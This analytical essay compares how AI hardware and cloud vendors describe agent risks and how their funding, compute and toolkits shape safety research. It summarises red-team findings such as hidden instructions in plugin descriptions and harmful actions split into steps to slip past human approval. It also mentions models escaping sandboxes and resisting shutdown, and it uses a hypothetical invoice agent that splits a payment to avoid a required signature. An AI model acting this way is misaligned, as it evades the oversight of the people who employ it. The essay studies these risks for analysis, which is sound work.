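The other chip makers mostly cite confidential computing when they argue that their AI hardware is trustworthy. It keeps data encrypted with a key that never leaves the chip. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which software it is running (attestation), which a customer can check before sending any data. Intel released an early version in 2015, and AMD followed within a couple of years. Arm announced its own design in 2021, and Nvidia added the feature to its AI chips soon afterwards.

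The dangers that prompted this were spying and theft. A hospital might want to use a rented AI system without showing patient records to the company that owns the machine, and a lab might want to rent out a model without letting anyone copy it. Theft of a powerful model is also a serious safety concern, because a thief could use it without the lab's safeguards.

Confidential computing protects a program from the owner of the machine, but it doesn't stop the program from harming others, which is the purpose of OpenShell and Sentry. The invoice agent can still pay a supplier twice when it runs on a confidential chip, and the machine's owner won't be able to see the mistake.

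Vendors have nonetheless begun to present confidential computing as a protection for agents. Red Hat, a software company that works with Nvidia on OpenShell, offers it on Nvidia hardware to protect running agents from compromise, even after another agent has been breached. The claim is fair because encryption can stop a hijacked agent from reading its neighbour's memory. But it doesn't cover an agent that misbehaves without an attacker's involvement.

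Intel, AMD and Arm put less weight on containing agents than Nvidia does, even though all four companies saw the same events that summer, so events alone don't explain what vendors talk about. The three emphasize a feature they already had, which fits both their expertise and their commercial interest, and the two are hard to separate here. AMD and Intel also make network processors of the same general type as BlueField, so a lack of suitable hardware doesn't explain the difference. Nvidia had more to lose from a slowdown in training than the others, since nearly all its revenue comes from data centres. It also has far more software engineers working on AI, which might be enough to explain the difference.

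## How do cloud and operating-system companies describe it?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google mostly describe the dangers of AI agents as access problems, much as Nvidia now does, while Apple describes AI risk mainly as a threat to privacy. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google have also published documents about dangers that access controls can't remove, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Those documents are written for different readers and mostly come from different departments, which explains much of the difference.

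### Microsoft

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose job is to attack AI systems before outsiders do, published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail. The team revised it a year later in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which lists seven additions.

Nearly all seven additions involve an attacker. For example, a plugin's description might contain hidden instructions that change what the agent does without changing any code, or a hijacked agent might claim permissions it doesn't have and the agent assigning the work might accept the claim. Microsoft uses "goal hijacking", which sounds like an alignment term, to mean an outsider's instructions that look like part of the task and quietly redirect the agent. None of the additions covers an agent that arrives at a bad goal by itself. The 2025 taxonomy did include some failures without an attacker. One was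 that a company may forget how to do work it hands to agents, a risk Microsoft could best reduce by selling fewer of them.

The red team spent the intervening year attacking working agents, and the weakness it exploited most consistently was human approval. People who see too many requests stop reading them. Attackers can also break a harmful action into steps, none of which clearly needs review. The invoice agent's three payments of $9,000 follow the same pattern, though no attacker planned them. Microsoft therefore advises developers to build approval requests from the actions the agent is about to take, not from the agent's description of them. It adds that testing the model alone won't find such sequences. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the system around the model, but the conclusion is correct, since an approval screen isn't part of the model.

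Microsoft attributes the revision partly to events. OpenClaw, the agent software that also prompted Nvidia's OpenShell, came out in January 2026. An early audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and within a week more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords and keys. There is also good evidence for the expertise explanation. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) traces the team's work back to a 2019 list of failures in older AI systems. That was long before the company had agents to sell or secure.

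The Windows documents are closer to a list of product features. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that when the company first let agents act on a user's PC, it turned the feature off by default and gave each agent a separate account and a contained workspace. By June 2026 Microsoft had three requirements for agents: containment, identity and manageability. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) lists products for each. Developers use Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, to specify which files and networks an agent may reach, and Windows enforces the limits. Entra gives the agent an identity, so that an investigator can tell its actions from its owner's. IT departments can use Intune to make isolation compulsory and Agent 365 to keep track of their agents. Nvidia's OpenShell also runs on MXC on Windows.

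A platform company can turn a fact about models into a requirement for platforms. For example, Microsoft notes that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes and proposes a stronger one, a very small virtual machine with hardware-backed isolation. The proposal is sensible, and Microsoft published it on 2 June, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who studies models would also want to know why they try to escape.

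In separate guidance for security chiefs, Microsoft sets its recommendations beside a column headed "How Microsoft delivers", which matches them to its own products. The red team's advice is less tied to Microsoft's products. For instance, a customer can pin every plugin to a specific version with any vendor's tools.

### Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) argues more strongly than Microsoft for controls outside the model. In January 2026 a centre at the US standards agency NIST asked companies how to secure agents, and AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the company's reply. AWS argues that ordinary secure development and security controls still apply, but that organisations should put a "security box" around the agent. This box is a set of fixed rules, much like Nvidia's infrastructure controls, that govern every tool and piece of data the agent can reach.

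AWS adds that the main selling point of agents is that they adapt to new situations, and that constraining them only through prompts or alignment is at odds with this. The objection is odd because alignment is supposed to make an agent adapt in ways its user would want, and a box restricts adaptation too. AWS says the box is a precondition for getting value from agents responsibly, but an alignment researcher could say the same about alignment.

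The reply to NIST describes five building blocks: isolated computing, identity, control of tools, monitoring and a protected place to run the model. AWS sells all five. Its isolation relies on Firecracker, software for small virtual machines that Amazon released in 2018, well before a market for agents existed. AWS also tells public-sector customers that their existing cloud controls "map directly to AI agent workloads". As with Nvidia's BlueField, the technology existed before the problem it is now meant to address, which is consistent with both commercial interest and expertise.

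However, some of the advice would slow customers down. AWS wants a human to make the final decision on financial transactions and changes to valuable data until the agent has a record of good recommendations. It also warns against asking for approval too often, because reviewers then approve by reflex and take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. AWS could have left this advice out if it only wanted to sell more agents.

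AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the invoice agent could only report which invoices match an order. At the second, it would prepare payments for a person to approve. At the third, it would pay within set limits after someone started it. At the highest, it would watch the mailbox and start by itself. The required controls on identity, memory, logging, isolation, boundaries and tools become stricter at each level. AWS does not advise waiting for more reliable models at any level.

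### What Amazon's 99 percent measures

Amazon also sells a filter for false statements, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of its cloud product Bedrock Guardrails. AWS says in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) that the checks deliver "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses from large language models". In Amazon's own published test, the filter neither gave the right verdict 99% of the time nor recognised 99% of correct answers, though most readers would take the claim to mean one or the other.

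An, Bayless and colleagues explain the checks in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models first translate a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules, into formal logic. When a chatbot answers a customer, three language models translate the answer into logic too. If their translations agree, a program called a solver works out whether the answer follows from the policy. The system approves an answer only if it must be true under the rules, so an answer that depends on something the customer hasn't mentioned doesn't pass.

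They tested this on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each, which makes 1,689 decisions.

| | Filter approved | Filter did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was valid | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not valid | 10 | 548 |

An and colleagues score the filter by what they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A filter that approved nothing would score 100 percent on this measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that it rewards abstention, so they also report that the filter approved 14.9 percent of the valid answers (169 of 1,131). About 42 percent of all its verdicts were correct, compared with 67 percent if it had approved every answer. About one in eighteen of the answers it approved was invalid.

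The advertised figure probably comes from the soundness score, but AWS doesn't define "accuracy" in its announcements. The same figure appeared in August 2025 in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), before Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted an earlier version of the paper in November, so AWS may have had another test in mind.

The design is easier to defend than the advertisement, because an airline may have to pay if its chatbot wrongly promises a refund, while an answer that fails the check can be revised or passed to a human. On real company policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent. The benchmark also used uncorrected translations of the policies. After several hours of human correction to the translation of Ryanair's refund policy, the filter wrongly approved none of the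 62 answers in a test and recognised 45.5 percent of the valid ones.

AWS promises "mathematical guarantees", and in its agent principles it calls the results "deterministic and provably correct". That is true of the solver's step, but language models do the translation first, and the guarantee holds only if they translate correctly. An and colleagues ran every question three times because those models don't always produce the same output.

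### Google

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) covers more than the Microsoft and Amazon documents. Its main list, *Risks*, has fifteen entries, from poisoned training data to stolen models. Each entry names who can reduce the risk, which may be "model creators", who train models, "model consumers", who build products with them, or both. Model creators can help reduce ten of the fifteen risks. Against prompt injection, for example, Google recommends filters as well as adversarial training, which is done on the model itself.

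Google assigns five risks to model consumers alone, including rogue actions, which are unintended actions by an agent. *Focus on Agents*, Google's extension of the framework, says the accidental kind is "sometimes known as misalignment". Google attributes it to mistakes in planning, reasoning or perceiving the surroundings, and gives the example of an agent that emails the wrong person named Mike. Google recommends user approval, minimal permissions and logs as controls.

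A confirmation button is a good remedy if misalignment means an email to the wrong Mike. The invoice agent that split a payment, however, planned well for a purpose the firm would have rejected. Google's definition barely covers such a case, and its list includes no steps for the company that trained the agent's model. This is surprising because Google owns Google DeepMind, which trains Gemini and employs many alignment researchers.

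The framework's origin helps explain the omission, because security engineers can restrict a program without knowing how anyone trained it. Google introduced SAIF in 2023 and describes it as a public version of the rules it uses to secure its own AI. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) had already named rogue actions and leaks of sensitive data as the two main risks from agents.

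SAIF also helps Google sell cloud services. Customers can fill in a self-assessment on Google's site and get a report on their risks. Google Cloud then asks, "Looking to address risks identified in your SAIF Risk Report?" It suggests Model Armor against prompt injection, Cloud Armor against floods of traffic, and consultants for much of the rest. But SAIF also includes risks beyond those Google could sell products against, such as training on data without permission and inferring people's private traits. These are at least as embarrassing for a company like Google as for its customers.

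### Apple

Apple's best-known document on AI risk, *Private Cloud Compute*, concerns the people who run the data centre. It describes Apple's service of the same name, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The server must use personal data only to answer the request, keep nothing afterwards, and make the data visible to no one else, "not even to Apple staff". The design also requires that technology and not just policy enforce the promise, that administrators have no special access to a running machine, that an attacker be unable to single out one user, and that outside researchers be able to check the software.

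In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that Nvidia processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip each provide part of the protection. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the service's five requirements haven't changed. The expansion made the privacy argument more commercially important to Apple, because customers' requests can now go to a company that earns much of its money from advertising.

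The new Siri is also becoming an agent. Sullivan (2026) points out in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that to run errands across several apps, it needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years. Private Cloud Compute, like other confidential computing, doesn't control what Siri does with the data, so Siri could still send a private reply to the wrong person.

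Apple's rule against keeping data conflicts with some of the other companies' advice. Amazon wants records of an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and Google wants both to be auditable. Apple's servers must not keep personal data in logs after responding. Apple could keep a record on the user's own device, but an investigator looking for a pattern of misbehaviour across thousands of users would have much less evidence. Whether logging makes an AI system safer depends on whether the greater concern is misbehaviour by the agent or misuse of the logged data by people who can read it.

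Apple's emphasis on privacy is some evidence against the idea that events determine what companies say. After months of news about insecure agents, Apple expanded its privacy service in the same month that Microsoft announced its containers. Apple wrote about keeping data from the operator, while Microsoft wrote about restricting agents, and each company's emphasis matched its product. But Apple was describing one service, not AI risk in general, so its omission of runaway agents is weaker evidence than the same omission would be in a framework like SAIF.

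### Risks and products side by side

| Company | Risk it names | What it offers | Notable omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Agents that reach files or networks they shouldn't | Microsoft Execution Containers | Why an agent would try to get out |
| Microsoft | Agents that nobody can identify or manage | Entra, Intune, Agent 365 | Whether to give an agent the job at all |
| Microsoft | Prompt injection | Defender | Bad goals that no attacker supplied |
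| Amazon | Agents with excessive permissions | AgentCore Identity, Gateway and Policy | Training as a way to make agents reliable |
| Amazon | Data leaking between agents | AgentCore, running on Firecracker | Reliance on one supplier for every control |
| Amazon | False answers about a written policy | Automated Reasoning checks | In the advertising, the valid answers that fail the check |
| Google | Prompt injection and leaks | Model Armor | Little, since SAIF also recommends adversarial training |
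| Google | Stolen models and poisoned data | Access controls and consulting | What an intact model might do |
| Google | Rogue actions | Advice on permissions, approvals and logs | Any role for the company that trained the model |
| Apple | Operators or intruders who read personal data | Private Cloud Compute | What the assistant does with data it may use |

The match is close, but partly because of the documents' subjects. A Windows security post will naturally describe Windows security. The SAIF entry on rogue actions is stronger evidence, because Google set out to list AI risks in general and who could reduce them, yet did not include model creators in that entry.

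### The frontier frameworks

Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind don't discuss only the risks their platforms could reduce. All three have frameworks for dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (2025) tracked three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy, which includes doing AI research. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published the same month, has nearly the same three. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework went further, adding harmful manipulation and giving more attention to models that might interfere with people's attempts to direct them or shut them down.

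A sandbox is little use against a chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen, because the harm is in the answer. Cloud companies sell filters that can block such an answer, but a thief who copies the model can run it without the filter. Protecting the model from theft is therefore a large part of these frameworks, and cloud companies know that work well. The current version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the company's approach as built on "a foundation of full-stack security".

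The frameworks also commit companies to steps that would reduce sales. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate, and Amazon promised not to deploy a model past a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Commercial interest alone wouldn't predict either promise. But governments had asked for these thresholds and promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where both companies signed commitments to provide them, and both frameworks appeared in February 2025, when they were due. The frameworks are therefore weak evidence of what either company would have volunteered. The first version of DeepMind's framework is better evidence because it came out a few days before the summit. Apple did not sign the Seoul commitments.

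DeepMind's framework clearly comes from the people who build models, and Amazon's covers the models that Amazon develops itself, not everything it rents out. Microsoft's is harder to place, but it seems to come from an office that supervises both the model builders and the sellers. It covers models that the company develops and deploys, within a wider programme of AI governance. Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, wrote the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), and her office sets rules for the whole company. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* that the latest internal rules treat models, platform services and applications as separate parts.

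By contrast, security staff wrote both the AWS and Microsoft documents, which supports the expertise explanation. A director in the security chief's office, a solutions architect and a security engineer wrote AWS's principles, and Microsoft's taxonomy comes from its red team. Apple is a partial exception because its machine-learning group is one of the five teams behind *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, though that document is still about privacy.

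But a company's expertise doesn't determine which documents its customers see. A bank that wants to run agents on Google Cloud will find SAIF, the questionnaire and the product list. The SAIF page on agents mentions misalignment but doesn't link to DeepMind's framework. Google could easily have added a link, but it might have made the bank reconsider.

### A claim about training

Vendor executives sometimes make claims about what training does to a model. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, whose moral status it considers highly uncertain. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks that AI systems aren't conscious and don't suffer. In *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026), TechSpot reports that he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing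 that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control.

Suleyman runs the part of Microsoft that trains its own models, so he fits the pattern of model builders talking about models. His view is also convenient for Microsoft, which sells AI as a tool and competes with Anthropic. Neither fact makes him wrong, and researchers could test his claim by training two copies of a model, only one of them on material about its own welfare, and comparing how readily each accepts correction or shutdown.

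Suleyman's worry is in some tension with Microsoft's case for Windows, which relies on containment to ensure that unpredictable behaviour "doesn’t translate into uncontrollable risk". If containment were enough, what a model had learned about its own welfare would matter much less. Suleyman evidently thinks control also depends on the goals a model acquires in training.

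## How do these companies influence what researchers study?

Vendors can affect safety research through grants, donated computing, jobs, conference sponsorship and their own papers. The presence of company money in a field is much easier to show than its effect on what researchers study. For example, a professor with an Amazon grant for work on agent permissions may have studied them for years before receiving it.

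### Grants

For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla searched the CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from fourteen technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Apple and Intel. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52 percent) had received at least one such grant or award. When they also counted past jobs, internships and company money for graduate study, the share rose to 84 percent (125 of 148).

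The remaining professors had published too little about their funding to be classified, so the true share is between 29 percent, if none of them ever had a company grant, and 73 percent, if all of them did.

In March 2022 Klaudia Jazwinska, a research fellow at Princeton, wrote in Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* that 84 percent of computer science professors "receive at least some industry funding". The number almost certainly comes from Abdalla and Abdalla, but their 84 percent covers only four elite universities, leaves out the professors they couldn't classify, and would count a professor whose only tie to industry was an internship twenty years ago. Their figure for actual funding is 52 percent, and it counts funding from any point in a professor's career.

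The companies don't seem to have singled out AI ethics professors for grants, though AI ethics is the field Abdalla and Abdalla worry most about. Of the professors they could classify in that field, 58 percent (19 of 33) had received company grants, the same share as among professors working on any kind of AI (48 of 83).

Recent calls for proposals show more directly what vendors want to pay for. In May 2026 Amazon (2026) named 68 award winners at 49 universities, from calls on information security, agents, automated reasoning, AWS cryptography, cybersecurity and abuse prevention, and sustainability. In its spring 2026 call on information security, reproduced in Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, Amazon asked for work on "AI agent access governance", including guardrails and ways to verify policies. Amazon sells products for all of this. An undated and apparently older version, Amazon's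 *AI for Information Security call for proposals*, asked instead for work on malware, intrusions and privacy in the cloud. The topics have changed with the concerns of Amazon's customers, and either commercial interest or events could explain the change.

Amazon influences research by choosing the topics and the winning proposals, but it has little control over the work once it has paid. According to the University of Central Florida's *Call for proposals*, a typical award in the autumn 2025 round was $70,000 to $80,000 in unrestricted cash, often with cloud credits, and Amazon kept no rights to the results.

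Nvidia's 2025 programme had an area called "Generative AI Alignment and Inference", according to Sorbonne University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* (2025). Nvidia's *Call for Proposals*, which is undated but probably later, covers "AI Inference, Agents, and Systems Software" and lists safety, alongside efficiency and reliability, as a way to improve agents. The title no longer includes "alignment", but the change may not have excluded much research. Oregon State University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* shows that Nvidia had used the word for ways of customising, enhancing and operating models, with explainability and reliability as examples. Of these, only explainability is close to what alignment researchers do.

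Nvidia also has a joint 2026 call for research proposals with NTHU, a university in Taiwan. One topic is running security work on data processing units, such as BlueField, the chip that runs Nvidia's Sentry monitor. Proposals were due four weeks before Nvidia launched Sentry, but the call also covers medical imaging and many other topics.

Microsoft's spring 2026 call on the future of work, which Granted AI also lists, is about teams of people and AI agents. Microsoft doesn't present it as safety research, but one of its themes is the attention overload that agents' notifications cause. This is close to the weakness that Microsoft's red team exploited most, which is that people approve requests without reading them.

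None of these topics is about why a model would deceive its developers or pursue a goal they didn't intend. Each vendor asks for research related to its own products, and its expertise explains that choice about as well as its commercial interest does.

### Donated computing

Academics often need computing power more than money. Nvidia offers grants of up to 30,000 hours on its H100 chips, according to Vanderbilt University, but a team can use at most eight chips at a time, for up to six months. A team running all eight day and night would need about 156 days to use the full grant, so the grant suits projects that are ready to start.

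The offer requires projects that use AI models to use Nvidia's own "wherever possible", and all other projects to make extensive use of Nvidia software. Amazon has a similar interest in calling for research on its own AI chip, Trainium, which the University at Albany's *Amazon Science* lists among the spring 2026 topics. A condition like Nvidia's clearly influences the work, though it affects the tools more than the question. Tools matter in safety research because somebody who studies deception in an Nvidia model can't assume that the results hold for OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

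Donated computing gives vendors influence because so few universities can afford their own. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to measure how unequal access to computing affects who publishes. In 2012, a neural network trained on graphics chips surprised most researchers by winning a well-known image-recognition contest, and AI research suddenly needed far more computing. Other areas of computer science changed much less, so Ahmed and Wahed combined data from conferences in those areas to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without the change.

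| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

This is causal evidence, which is rare in this literature, but it is about who publishes rather than what they study. Ahmed and Wahed found that large technology firms write more about deep learning than universities do. This difference between groups doesn't show that anyone switched topics.

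The same two researchers extended the work with Neil Thompson in a 2023 *Science* article, which MIT IDE introduces in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. They found that by 2021, image-recognition models from industry were on average 29 times as large as those from universities, and industry was building 96 percent of the largest AI models, up from 11 percent in 2010.

A shortage of computing power could push academics towards system-level safety even if no vendor wanted it to. A university group can test a sandbox with any model it can rent, but it may have to train a large model several times to find out how training produces a bad tendency. Open-weight models partly make up for the shortage because academics can retrain them. Nvidia, a chip maker, has made model-level research easier by releasing some of these models.

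### The hardware lottery

Chips can also affect research even when companies don't donate them. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that some research ideas win because they suit the hardware and software of the time, not because they are better than the alternatives. Hooker worked at Google, which makes AI chips.

Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at the large matrix multiplications they required. The networks began to work well when researchers ran them on graphics chips that companies had designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

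Capsule networks, by contrast, rely on unusual operations that run very badly on AI chips. Their inventors wanted to fix known weaknesses in image recognition, such as trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks might have failed anyway, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current AI. Chip designers now optimise for transformers, the design behind most language models, so researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps. The paper also notes that focusing on what works on today's chips can speed up progress. Researchers can also influence manufacturers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to make those chips.

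The hardware lottery doesn't seem to favour system-level safety methods over model-level ones. Attacking a model thousands of times and training it further on safety data are mostly model-level methods, while running a guardrail beside it is system-level. All three use the same operations as ordinary AI, so they get cheaper with each generation of chips. A permission check needs so little computing that the chip hardly matters.

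AI systems with a completely different design, which someone might build to be easier to understand or verify, are more likely to be at a disadvantage because they would have to compete with transformers on chips made for transformers. A method can still succeed despite this if a company wants it. For example, the solvers behind Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks mostly run on ordinary processors, yet Amazon sells the checks and funds research in the field.

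### Jobs and conferences

The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from about 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020, according to the *Science* article. Companies were also hiring eight times as many AI professors as in 2006. Students who hope to work at Nvidia or Google have a reason to choose a thesis that those companies will value, even if they never apply for a grant. Nvidia's doctoral fellowship makes this link explicit by requiring a summer internship, according to Granted AI.

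Some researchers work for both research institutes and technology companies. The faculty of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, has included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. About a third of the institute's funding came from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that it has said little about its funders' ethical controversies, but they accept that funding isn't necessarily the reason.

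Companies are also the main sponsors of the conferences where computer scientists publish. Jazwinska reviewed the websites of 25 leading conferences for 2019 to 2021. Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind were six of the ten organisations that sponsored the most conferences. At one conference in 2021, a sponsor that gave $50,000 or more got 34 benefits, such as access to students looking for jobs.

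Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, commented on Princeton CITP's post that sponsors usually pay for extras such as student travel, while registration fees cover the core costs, so the conferences could go on without sponsors. Another commenter thought that companies sponsor conferences mostly to recruit. Both points make it doubtful that sponsorship has much effect on which papers the conferences accept.

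Workshop organisers influence what researchers study because they choose the subject and the speakers. Abdalla and Abdalla found that all but one of the ethics workshops held between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception featured four heads of AI from big banks. They also describe a workshop by Google researchers that focused more on keeping data from adversaries than on privacy as a human right. This frame, in Entman's sense, presents privacy as a problem engineers can address.

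### What two vendor papers count as a safety problem

Vendors also publish research themselves. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, January 2025) describes what Microsoft's AI Red Team learned from more than 80 operations against over 100 products. It uses "safety" for illegal or harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, and "security" for problems such as stolen data. The invoice agent that splits a payment to avoid a signature fits neither category, since it writes nothing offensive and nobody has attacked it.

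Microsoft sells the systems that surround AI models, but commercial interest alone wouldn't have led it to write this paper. In four of the paper's five case studies the fault is in the model, with poor safety training in three and gender bias in one. Only in the fifth is it in the surrounding system, where an outdated video component let attackers reach internal resources. The red team also criticises other researchers for assuming an attacker and overlooking harm to ordinary users, and argues that regulation can help by making attacks more costly.

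In "Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products", Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team mention deception and self-replication only among the open questions at the end, where they ask how red teams should test for them. The same team's 2026 list of new ways that agents fail is nearly all about attackers. A red team tests what its company is about to sell, so Microsoft's products help to set the team's research agenda even if no executive interferes.

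Nvidia's equivalent, written with the AI security company Lakera, starts from a much wider definition. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent harm from misalignment, misuse or system error, and treats safety as emerging from models, tools and data together. Its list of risks includes misaligned, deceptive and colluding agents. In one example, similar to the split payment, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and it cancels a doctor's appointment to make room for work.

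The experiments are narrower. Ghosh and colleagues attacked AI-Q, an Nvidia research assistant that searches documents and the web and writes a report. It follows fixed steps and its tools can only read, so it can go wrong in only a few ways. They ran each of 21 attacks five times in each of 22 scenarios, for a total of 2,310 runs, and measured the damage at three points in each run. In a second experiment, with 2,200 requests for harmful content, a guardrail and stricter prompts cut the share that succeeded from 24.0 to 3.7 percent. Nvidia makes its own guardrails, but this one was a free product from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the experiment wasn't simply an advertisement for Nvidia.

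Ghosh and colleagues say that their measures "cannot yet" detect misaligned goals or deception, and that they studied attacks, not accidents. Misaligned goals and deception are hard to measure. Even when judging the results of attacks, the team's automated judge agreed with people only 76.8 percent of the time. But the team also released more than 10,000 records of its runs, which make further study of attacks on agents easier and do little for the study of misaligned goals. This is the pattern that Frickel and colleagues described in *Undone Science*.

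### How much attention company-funded papers get

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity...* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded them. Companies funded less than 2 percent of papers before 2015, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, when the data end. Researchers sometimes forget to thank a funder, and many don't mention donated computing, so the real shares are probably higher.

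The main result, that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none, rests on an unsound comparison. The percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. (A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each.) This gives 570/4,801, or 12 percent, for company-funded papers and 893/25,190, or 4 percent, for papers with other funding. A paper with other funding therefore needed 893 citations to count as highly cited, while a company-funded paper needed only 570. The h-index also tends to grow more slowly than the number of papers, so this method tends to give smaller groups higher percentages.

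Medians are a fairer comparison, and they still show a large gap. The median company-funded paper has 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Companies may fund better work or better-known people, and they publish popular tools that users have to cite.

Company-funded papers disproportionately cite one another, by about two percentage points, but Gnewuch and colleagues found that papers in the other two groups cite their own group even more disproportionately. The "insularity" in the title is therefore weaker than the word suggests.

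### Has the money changed anyone's topic?

The Computing Community Consortium (2019), which represents American computing researchers, said that closer ties with companies might affect, among other things, which topics professors and students pursue, and asked for further investigation. There is still little evidence of such an effect. Abdalla and Abdalla counted financial ties, and Gnewuch and colleagues counted citations, but neither study followed researchers to see whether they changed topics after a grant. Ahmed and Wahed come closest to measuring the effect because they studied who publishes, and a change in who publishes probably changes the mix of topics too.

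A more recent essay, Varma's *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research* (2026), argues that companies steer AI research by rewarding agreeable work with salaries, careers and prestige. It shows where the investment goes, but it still doesn't compare researchers who took company money with those who didn't.

The clearest evidence of interference comes from leaked documents, which showed that Google had told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public-relations staff about research on some subjects. The tobacco industry went further. Lawyers at its research council turned down proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking, and the public learned of this only through lawsuits. Abdalla and Abdalla emphasize the parallel but say they can't prove that technology companies have any such intention. They think funding distorts research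 whatever the funder intends.

Dietterich replied to Jazwinska that nobody had shown that companies control the research agenda. He argued that academics, companies and governments all want AI that is reliable, private and secure, so they would fund much the same work independently. He added that companies have hired so many professors that the professors may be setting the companies' agenda. His argument is convincing for agent permissions, since many people with nothing to sell want agents to have fewer permissions. But Dietterich made an exception for questions about power and the effects of AI on society, where he said academics have to act as a counterweight to companies and need steady money from governments and foundations. Research on whether firms should buy fewer agents probably falls under that exception too.

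Vendor funding can also change what the field as a whole studies when vendors and researchers already share interests. Suppose ten researchers study agent permissions, ten study deception in models, and each group publishes ten papers a year. A vendor then funds the permissions group, which hires students and starts publishing twenty. Nobody has changed topic or written anything they don't believe, but the share of papers about permissions has risen from half to two-thirds, and the new students have learned to work on permissions.

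Amazon and Nvidia have records that could show how much their grants influence what researchers study, because they know which proposals they narrowly rejected. If those applicants studied the same topics as the winners with less money, the grants would be changing how much work gets done on each topic. The grants would be changing what people choose to study if the rejected applicants moved to other subjects.

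## What do their open-source toolkits measure, and what do they leave out?

Toolkits, which are free software packages for testing or constraining AI systems, reach more people than research grants because anyone can download them. An engineer who has never read a paper on AI safety may learn what the subject covers from a toolkit's list of tests. Vendors' toolkits mostly measure failures that a program can recognise in a model's output, such as different approval rates for men and women, offensive text, or an answer the model should have refused to give. They rarely cover harm caused by a series of individually acceptable steps, and they can't determine whether a company should have built the system at all.

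Researchers know most about the vendors' older toolkits, which deal with fairness, because they have watched people use them.

### The fairness toolkits

IBM released AI Fairness 360 and Google released the What-If Tool in 2018, and Microsoft had released Fairlearn by 2020. All three help developers check whether a model treats groups of people differently, and IBM's and Microsoft's toolkits also include methods for reducing those differences.

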